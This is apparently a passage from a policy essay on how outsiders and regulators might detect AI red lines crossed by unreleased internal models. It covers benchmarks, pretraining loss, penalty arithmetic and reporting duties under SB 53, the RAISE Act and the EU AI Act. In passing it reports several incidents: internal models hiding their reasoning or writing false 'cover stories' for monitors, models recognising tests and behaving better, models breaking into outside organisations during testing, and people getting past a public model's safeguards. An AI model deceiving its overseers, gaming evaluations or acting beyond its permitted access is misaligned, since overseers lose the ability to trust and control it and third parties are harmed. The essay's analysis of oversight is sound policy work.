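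These events can also be read more hopefully. Within ten weeks of the intrusion, the public knew about break-ins by models from all four companies, and Anthropic had volunteered its cases and urged competitors to conduct similar reviews. Because the companies used an outside testing firm, people beyond each company also knew what had happened, which may have made the Meta and Google stories harder to keep secret. But if a company tested and used a model entirely on its own premises, fewer people could disclose an incident.

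### What employees told Axios

Employees can report what a model does inside a company even when it has harmed nobody outside. On 24 November Mills reported in Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some sources thought the safety problems holding back release could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees complained that executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were, and people who knew the models feared that executives would put profit first.

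The number of sources makes it hard to dismiss the report as one person's grievance. However, worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter, so the sources' views may not be typical. "Far more powerful" is also vague, since it could describe the gap of one to six months that Anthropic's published scores imply for earlier in the year, or a much larger gap that had opened since.

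The most serious claim for red lines came from sources who told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely, or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. These researchers had evidently caught some of the deception, so their account does not establish that a model could consistently mislead its designers, which is the threshold in the Beijing red line on deception. It does suggest that companies may be close to that line with models the public has never seen, which no launch or break-in had revealed.

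Both companies replied, and in the statements Mills quotes, neither disputed having stronger models internally. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training, and also cited delays to a recent model's pretraining.

A regulator could use the Axios report as grounds for asking questions, but hardly as proof of a breach. Mills gave no model name or date for the claims about hidden reasoning, so an investigator would not know which records to request. Employees could supply those details, but only by revealing confidential information that might identify them as the source.

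## What do product launches and public benchmarks fail to show?

Unlike the employees' accounts in Axios, a product launch gives outsiders a named model, a date and abilities they can test. Several independent groups test new models and chart the results. A regulator could use these charts to notice that a model had crossed a red line, but only if the model reached the testers soon afterwards and their tests were hard enough to measure its abilities.

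### Who tests which models

Epoch AI's capability index lists well over a hundred models by release date and gives most of them a 90% uncertainty range. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Among other models, the top score rose by only 6 points a year.

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR records how long people take to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. It then fits a curve to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's results from November 2026, which cover public models. METR also sees some internal models, but only by private agreement with the companies.

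Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes a combined score called the Intelligence Index. A testing firm can score a limited-release model only if the developer gives the firm access.

### Models that are missing or late

A model that its developer never releases normally does not appear on these charts. Model 2 and OpenAI's Internal Model 1 are examples, and outsiders know of them only because the companies disclosed them. Some of the missing models are experiments too narrow to sell. Others are missing because a company considers them too dangerous to release, and those are more likely than most to have crossed a red line.

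Other models appear late on public benchmarks. Mythos Preview is not among the record holders on Epoch AI's list, although Anthropic's own index put it about eight points above Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch gives Opus 4.6 a score of 154.98, so if the two scales are roughly comparable, Mythos Preview would have scored about 163 when Anthropic announced it on 7 April. The public record was then 158.55, and it came close to 163 only with GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April and Fable 5 on 9 June.

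A constant delay is hard to notice on a chart. If every company waited four months before releasing each model, the public curve would have the same shape as the internal one, but four months behind. A lengthening delay is more misleading, because it makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose the delay grew from one month to four over a year. The public would see only nine months of internal progress in that year, and might conclude that AI development had slowed by a quarter. Anthropic's current pause on releases could have this effect.

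### Public versions that can do less

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so Fable 5, the public version, does worse on tasks that its safeguards block. Suppose, for illustration, that Mythos 5 can solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks and that Fable 5's safeguards block 70% of them, regardless of difficulty. Fable 5 would then score 24%. A tester who counted refusals as failures would greatly underestimate what the model could do for Anthropic's employees, or for anyone who got past the safeguards, as Amazon's researchers reportedly did in June.

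A general index would hardly register the safeguards, because it covers many fields besides the few they affect.

A company can also give its own staff more computing power per answer than customers get. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 158.67 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version, scores 161.71. At 14 points a year, the difference equals about two and a half months of progress. Employees could presumably run a model at a setting too expensive to sell, and no public chart would include the result.

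Test conditions can hide a change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI generally found that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, but it found no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML V2. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies had not focused their recent training on such restricted conditions.

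### Tests that have become too easy

By early 2026, METR's tests were close to the limit of what they could measure. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do most of the tasks, and few were long enough that it might fail, so METR had little evidence of the task length at which the model's success rate fell to 50%. METR also had to guess how long people would need for many of the long tasks.

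The top of that interval is about twelve times the bottom. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, it estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the interval for Opus 4.6 spans almost eleven months of progress. The intervals for two models released half a year apart could have overlapped, and a regulator could not then have been sure that the later model was better.

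Harder tests help, but they also change the measurements of older models. METR's January revision raised its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. If a red line were set at a time horizon of four hours, a 55% increase would move a model's estimate from three hours to 4.65 and put it over the line, even though the model itself had not changed.

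The same proportional increase in time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

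In November METR added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that were more open-ended. In one, models had to design tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such a task is valuable for a red line on self-improvement because choosing what to test is part of AI research. But METR's staff had to judge the results themselves, which is slower than having a computer check code.

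A good score on a test of behaviour may also be no evidence that a model has kept to a red line on deception or power seeking, because the model may recognise the test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, used AI agents to examine 19 tests of whether models behave well and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

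### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published measurements that no public tracker could have produced. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, gave the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code the company had written for its own use. Pachocki admitted that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought it more urgent for the industry to agree on safety measures.

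*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.8 gives 0.22. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over a long text, and lower is better.

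Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next word or word fragment rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second (e^0.156 ≈ 1.17). Other ways of fitting the trend give factors from four to ten. METR left a further point out of the fit because it belonged to an internal model. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that model was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

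Public trackers had not shown this acceleration. Neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index has a break in its trend at that time, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of a METR research note. The highest score on Epoch's list rose at about 12.5 points a year in the six months before 5 February 2026 and at about 18.4 points a year in the four months after it. But the uncertainty range for the model that set the February record is six points wide, almost as large as the whole rise that followed, so the difference between the two rates could easily be noise.

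The trackers may have missed the acceleration because they measure something else. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining that rewards a model for successful answers. Kaplan stresses that this stage does not affect pretraining loss. Mowshowitz sees little difference between the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 scored 27 points higher on Epoch's index.

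METR's researchers suggest that benchmark scores depend on both how well a model predicts text and how well it uses a long answer to work through a problem. OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between these abilities. If progress in 2026 shifted from better reasoning to better prediction, the index could have kept rising steadily despite the change. METR presents this in an unpolished research note as a possible explanation, not a finding.

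In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress isn't reflected in a model's loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch's index still rose over time, 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models. If it does, a regulator who tracked only loss would miss about half of all progress.

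The acceleration may be less dramatic than the factor of seven suggests. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was now catching up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together, so people who followed the company closely could have expected a jump, but could not have known its size. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code was small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how its models divide text into pieces. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

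Public indices sometimes show that a company's progress has sped up. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist says in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025, which METR studied with inside access, is visible in Epoch's ordinary index even without internal models. Anthropic's slope roughly doubled, much as OpenAI's had in 2024. But the index doesn't show the cause, and the explanations differ. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI doing AI research, whereas nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had gotten earlier. Applying a red line on self-improvement would require knowing which explanation is right.

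Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based partly on loss, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A company would cross such a limit during pretraining, long before a launch. Outsiders could not calculate the loss because they have neither the unreleased model nor OpenAI's private code. In 2026 they learned of the change about nine months after it began, and only because OpenAI chose to publish.

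### How far a model can improve during a delay

A simple calculation illustrates what such delays could mean. Suppose a company's best model crosses a red line on the day employees start using it, and outsiders find out when the company releases it L months later. Meanwhile the company keeps building better models. If capability doubles every d months, the best internal model will by then have improved by a factor of

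2^(L/d).

METR's time horizon can serve as a proxy for capability here. METR has two estimates of the horizon's doubling time since 2024, 109 days (3.6 months) and 89 days (2.9 months). Mythos Preview was in use for about 1.5 months before Anthropic announced it. Fable 5 launched about 3.5 months after Mythos Preview was first used, which is slightly less than the 4-month delay in the table. The 12-month delay is hypothetical.

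| Delay before outsiders find out | Growth if capability doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 2.9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 17 times |

If a red line prohibited models that could do 100-hour tasks, then after a six-week delay a regulator would face a model somewhat stronger than the one that crossed the line. After four months, the company would have a model that could do tasks of about 220 to 260 hours. After a year, it would have one that could do tasks of about 1,000 to 1,700 hours, which could be a different kind of model from the one that crossed the line.

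Halving the time capability takes to double squares the improvement over any given delay. If capability doubled every two months instead of every four, a four-month delay would mean a fourfold improvement instead of a twofold one, and a year's delay a 64-fold one instead of an eightfold one. A regulator that tolerated a certain delay in 2025 might therefore need a much shorter one if AI research speeds up.

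These figures assume that growth is steady and that the company keeps training throughout. Growth in time horizon is also not the same as growth in danger, and Fithian's results imply that equal multiples are not equally hard to achieve. A pause like Anthropic's would reduce the factor if the company actually stopped improving the models it used.

### Why a large penalty may not deter

Withholding a model also weakens the threat of punishment. In the simplest account, a penalty S deters a developer from a gain G only if

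p × S > G,

where p is the chance that the developer gets caught. If regulators rely on launches, p is the chance that the developer releases the model multiplied by the chance that outsiders then recognise the breach. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this, with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40.

| What the developer does | Chance of release | Chance of recognition after release | p | Expected penalty | Smallest penalty that would deter |
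|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to sell the full model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 28.8 | about 14 |
| Plans to sell a version with strong safeguards | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 10.8 | about 37 |
| Will probably keep the model inside | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 6.4 | about 63 |
| Will never release the model | 0 | Does not apply | 0 | 0 | No penalty is enough |

The penalty of 40 easily deters a developer that plans to sell the full model, barely deters one that plans to sell a restricted version, and does not deter one that will probably keep the model in-house.

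A regulator can't necessarily make up for a low p with a harsher penalty, because the developer decides whether to release the model and can take the penalty into account. Suppose using the model internally brings the developer 10, and selling it would bring a further 20. With a penalty of 40 and a 0.8 chance of recognition, the expected penalty for selling is 32, which is more than the 20 gained. The developer would therefore keep the model internal and still be 10 better off than if it had obeyed the rule, and it would do the same if the penalty were 400. If the penalty were only 20, the expected penalty for selling would be 16, so the developer would sell the model and end up 14 ahead.

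No penalty deters the breach in this example, because the developer can gain from using the model internally without risk. A penalty tied to launches can deter a developer that gains only by selling its model, much as He Jiankui could gain only by going public.

In practice, leaks, break-ins and talkative employees mean that p, the chance of discovery without a launch, is seldom zero. If p were 5%, the penalty would have to exceed 200 to deter a gain of 10. At 25%, it would have to exceed 40.

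### What launches can establish

A launch does set a lower limit on what a company can build. If a public model can carry out a prohibited kind of cyberattack, regulators know, without inside information, that its developer had a model with that ability by the launch date. They can also reasonably suspect that competitors of similar strength are close to having one.

This lower limit applies only to the kind of work the test measures. In another note, from March 2026, METR examined code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. A high score therefore shows that a model can pass such tests, but its practical ability may be lower than the score suggests.

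Outsiders can also use launches to estimate what is coming. On Epoch's list, the record rose from 136.64 in September 2024 to 150.00 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Extending a straight line through those two points gives a record of 162.4 on 9 June 2026, and Fable 5, which came out that day, scored 162.48. The match was this close partly by luck, since the uncertainty in the 2024 score alone would have allowed a forecast anywhere from about 161 to 166. Still, someone with no knowledge of internal models could have forecast the public record ten months ahead to within a few points. Anthropic's internal models have been one to six months ahead of its public ones, so adding that much progress to the forecast would have given a rough estimate of how capable its internal models were.

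Forecasts of time horizons have been less accurate. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's estimates to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of 89 days, that is about three and a half months of progress either way, close to the average lead of Anthropic's internal models over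 its public ones. METR's chart can therefore give a good idea of how fast AI is improving, but it is too imprecise to establish whether a company's internal model has passed a particular level.

Extrapolation can also overestimate what models do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The companies' data come from real research work, which is messier than METR's tasks, and METR's November results also showed that models lag in judgement. Benchmarks are probably a fair guide to what a model can do for a red line on cyberattacks, where a computer can often check success. For a red line on self-improvement, a regulator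 without records of how the company uses its models could badly overestimate or underestimate them.

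## Must anyone outside the company be told about a model that is never released?

A regulator who wants records of how a company uses its internal models needs a law that requires the company to provide them. Suppose a company in California starts using a new model on 1 February 2027 but never sells it. Training took 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, and employees soon rely on the model for most of their research. The company earned several billion dollars in 2026 and has an office in New York and researchers in Dublin.

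California and New York laws would require the company to send those states confidential summaries of any assessment it made of catastrophic risks from using the model. It might also have to report to the European Commission, depending on how the Commission and the courts interpret the EU's AI Act. None of these laws clearly requires it to tell the public that the model exists.

California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, in a version the governor signed in March 2026. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how companies can comply with the AI Act. At the federal level, the United States has only an executive order from June 2026.

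| Rule | What triggers a duty | What the company must provide | Who receives it | How soon | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | No |
| SB 53, incidents | Discovery of a critical safety incident | A short description | The same office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Only in anonymous yearly totals |
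| RAISE Act, internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | No |
| RAISE Act, incidents | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | A short description | The same office | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Only in anonymous yearly totals |
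| AI Act, notification | Training passes 10^25 operations, if the Act covers the model | A notice | European Commission | Two weeks | Possibly, since the Commission publishes a list of such models |
| Code of Practice, model report | Placing the model on the market, which may include internal use | Detailed test results and a risk assessment | The Commission's AI Office | When the company places the model on the market | No |
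| Code of Practice, incidents | A serious incident at any stage of the model's life | An incident report | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| US executive order | A planned release | Access to the model, voluntarily | Federal government | Up to 30 days before release | No |

### California and New York

*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) requires a developer to publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model. The law defines deploying as making a model available to a third party for use, and excludes giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it. A developer could therefore hire outside testers without having to publish a report on the model. It must still publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, but the framework need not name any model.

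The quarterly summary covers "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A company that used its model to build a successor without human approval would have to mention this in the summary only if its own assessment connected it to a catastrophic risk.

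The threshold for incident reports is also high. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or the damage from a catastrophic risk, so the break-ins of 2026 would not have qualified under them. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if nobody was testing for such behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is the part of SB 53 closest to the Beijing red line on deception. It could apply to the false "cover stories" that employees described to Axios, but the company would be the first to judge whether the risk had materially increased.

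The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer may say nothing about its model, but this rule makes any description it gives of the dangers somewhat more credible.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this and strengthens some of it. Large developers must register with the state and renew every two years. The registration identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but not its models. New York can also adopt further reporting rules without new legislation. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty would be 0.01% of that revenue, which is probably small compared with what the company gains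 from an internal model.

In both states, only large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must submit the summaries. If a company like Safe Superintelligence kept to its plan of selling nothing until it had built superintelligence, it would not reach that figure before then. It would still have to report critical incidents if its model exceeded the computing threshold, but New York's penalty for not reporting them applies only to large developers. The revenue test spares small companies paperwork, but it also exempts developers that sell nothing, whose models outsiders are least likely to learn about through the market.

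### When does internal use count in the EU?

The AI Act imposes duties on a company that places a general-purpose model on the market. This can include a model the company never sells, because the Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a company that builds its own model into such a system has placed the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal models in regular use would be covered, because employees can't do much with a model without tools and connections around it.

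The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. But it says the relevant duties should always apply to models that pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The hypothetical model would probably be one of these, since the Act presumes a systemic risk above 10^25 operations.

European law might still cover the model if it runs in California. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that the Act could apply if a foreign developer gives staff in the EU the output of an internal system, and the researchers in Dublin would be such staff.

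Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to receive mainly the company's general safety framework for an internal-only model, because the Code ties the detailed report on a model to its placement on the market. This seems inconsistent with their reading of Recital 97, under which internal use can count as market placement. If that reading is correct, the office should receive the detailed report too, since it is hard to see why a company could treat the model as marketed for some duties but not for the report.

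The Code binds only companies that signed it. Tech Policy Press reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that has not signed must still obey the Act, but it can try to show compliance in another way.

### The dispute over research and testing

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Whether this exemption protects OpenAI and Anthropic began to matter in practice after their models broke into other organisations during tests. Both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, according to Foo (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that they also handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal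 requests for information.

By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers had questioned this in October because both incidents happened during tests.

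The case for the exemption is that developers need to find out what a model can do before anyone depends on it, and treating every test as a product launch would discourage testing. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies did not intend to test their models on real targets, so lawyers can disagree about whether an accident turned an exempt laboratory test into a real-world one.

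MLex (2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, as arguing that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating outside the company. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to say how it interprets the exemption. He thinks the law will need updating if the Commission reads it broadly. The first major amendment to the Act had come into force that summer, but evidently did not settle the dispute.

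The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the companies' testing, "might constitute market placement", and that it would judge each incident separately. Lagodinsky replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. The case-by-case approach also gives a company some room to decide for itself that its model is exempt and send nothing until the Commission objects.

The hypothetical company would have a weaker defence than OpenAI or Anthropic, because its employees use the model for their daily work and months of such use would be hard to describe as a test. It might instead rely on a narrower exemption for systems that serve only scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption covers systems such as models built for safety experiments, but not those that speed up the development of commercial products. Even if the Commission lost a case over the summer's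 tests, it could argue that regular internal use falls under the Act.

Restricting access to the European market would have little effect on a model that isn't sold. The Next Web reports that the Commission can impose such a restriction, while Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex, says that it cannot. The remaining penalty is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, which is 300 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

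### An executive order tied to release

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which companies give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare, the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Because access is timed to a release date, a company that does not plan to release a model could follow the framework faithfully without mentioning that model.

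Officials may ask about internal models anyway. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders could not find out whether officials ask.

### Three gaps, tested against the law in December 2026

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in the rules as they stood in January 2026: their scope was unclear, assessments were too infrequent for systems that keep changing, and regulators depended on what companies chose to tell them. Since then, New York has finished amending its law and the Commission has gained the power to enforce the AI Act.

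Their main complaint about the scope of the American laws was that both require companies to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The final New York text still does not define it. This makes little difference for the hypothetical model, because hardly anyone would deny that a model doing most of a company's research is used extensively. The ambiguity matters more during the first weeks, when ten researchers are trying the model and the number grows every day. It does not affect the quarterly summaries, which both states require after any assessment of internal use, extensive or not.

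The second gap remains because a model can improve a great deal between two quarterly summaries through further training and new tools. If capability doubles every 2.9 to 3.6 months, as METR's estimates imply, the best internal model would become about 1.8 to 2 times as capable in the three months between summaries. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it, so a company could start using a model and announce it before the next summary is due.

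The EU's Code requires a new assessment when a model changes materially, rather than on a fixed schedule. But the company decides whether a change is material. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. If the company considers each change too small to matter, the model may be substantially different by March without triggering a new assessment.

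Kwon and Casper's third point is that a regulator has to know about a model before it can demand information about it. Their example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but a company could use a powerful model internally for years without the department hearing of it.

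The events of 2026 partly support this. The AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after they had announced the break-ins, but it also sent requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, most of which had announced no break-in. According to Constantin, the first requests covered model security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. A regulator can ask every well-known developer the same questions, including whether it has a model it does not sell, so the circular problem is much less serious for Anthropic or Google than for a developer the regulator has never heard of.

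In the EU, refusing an information request, misleading the regulator or blocking a model evaluation "is finable on its own", Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web. The European Commission may also interview staff during investigations and has added 38 people to the AI Office, according to Fortune (2026). By contrast, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law provides for an independent check of those summaries. California would learn about the model sooner, but the EU would be better able to check whether the company's account was true.

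### Models below the compute threshold

If the company had trained an equally capable model with 8 × 10^25 operations instead of 2 × 10^26, it would not have to tell California or New York anything about it. Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the summaries and incident reports cover only such models. California "encourages" developers to report incidents with smaller ones.

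Models this small can now be among the best. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, confirmed that this included reinforcement learning. These models would therefore stay below California's threshold, even though the law counts reinforcement learning and other later training.

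Anthropic's strongest models may still be covered by the law. A reply to backslashN pointed out that the statement was compatible with the Mythos and Fable models using more than 10^26 operations. The statement also covered only released models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the charts in Kaplan's post include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and the last was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Unless Anthropic says how much computing power these models took, outsiders cannot tell whether it had to inform California about them.

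Lawmakers chose computing power because a developer can predict it before training begins, but can only estimate what the finished model will be able to do. However, the thresholds stay the same while training methods improve. Suppose that each year a developer needs only a third as many operations to reach the same capability. A model that took 10^26 operations in the first year would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after that. By then the American laws would no longer cover it, but it would still be just above the EU's threshold, and a year later it would be below that too. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold as posing a systemic risk, but only if it knows about the model.

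SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. A compute threshold is hard for outsiders to verify. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders may have assumed that the law covered models it did not. The recommendations go to the legislature, and the old definition will remain in force at least until lawmakers act.

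### What the companies promise

The public can learn more about internal models through Anthropic's own policy than through any of these laws. The policy requires periodic risk reports, and in the August 2026 report the company disclosed Model 2, which it did not plan to release. Anthropic was also not legally required to publish the figures it released in September on how much of its research AI leads.

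The policy lets Anthropic control which details become public. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's autumn assessment, and it redacted much of the key evidence, saying rivals could use the information to move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that some evidence is missing and roughly what it concerned, but they cannot judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

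Other companies' policies also cover internal use, but they focus on assessment rather than disclosure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies to important agents that only employees use if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 extends its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The company also aims to tell governments when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses a serious risk that the company has not reduced. Neither version commits the company to regular public reports that would name an unreleased model.

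State law can make such promises enforceable. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, and New York can fine one that does not. If a company's framework committed it to regular risk reports, breaking that commitment could be illegal, at least for models above the compute threshold. If the company withdrew the commitment, it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. But these rules also give a cautious company a reason to promise as little as possible.

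### Other countries

Countries need to know whether companies elsewhere are respecting an international red line. Suppose the hypothetical company's April summary admitted that its model had started to design a successor without human approval. Staff in California with a specific need to know could read the summary. SB 53 allows the state to pass incident reports to the federal government, but does not list the quarterly summaries among the documents the state may share. New York may give its summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase the act does not define. Neither state has to inform the EU or the British or Chinese governments.

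Even governments that know about a model may have to wait for access. In May 2026 the Commission promised to obtain access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In June Anthropic agreed in principle to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, test the model. Testing began in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA received OpenAI's Astra within about a week of that model's release. If Anthropic had never announced Mythos, the Commission would not have known to ask for it.

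A confidential report on an AI model goes to only one government, whereas data from a sensor network that detects a nuclear test go to every member state, including those that distrust the country responsible. China could not tell an American company that had nothing to report from one that had reported a breach to California, and the United States would have the same difficulty with Chinese companies that report to Beijing. Each government might then suspect the other of tolerating breaches, even if both were enforcing the red line at home.

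## What else could reveal that a red line was crossed inside a company?

Companies write the summaries that California and New York require, so a summary can show that a red line was crossed only if the company noticed and chose to mention it. Regulators could also rely on fuller disclosure, periodic outside assessments, assessors who work inside the company, or records of computing power. Some researchers propose that companies release their models sooner. These methods differ in what they detect, whose consent they need and who learns the result.

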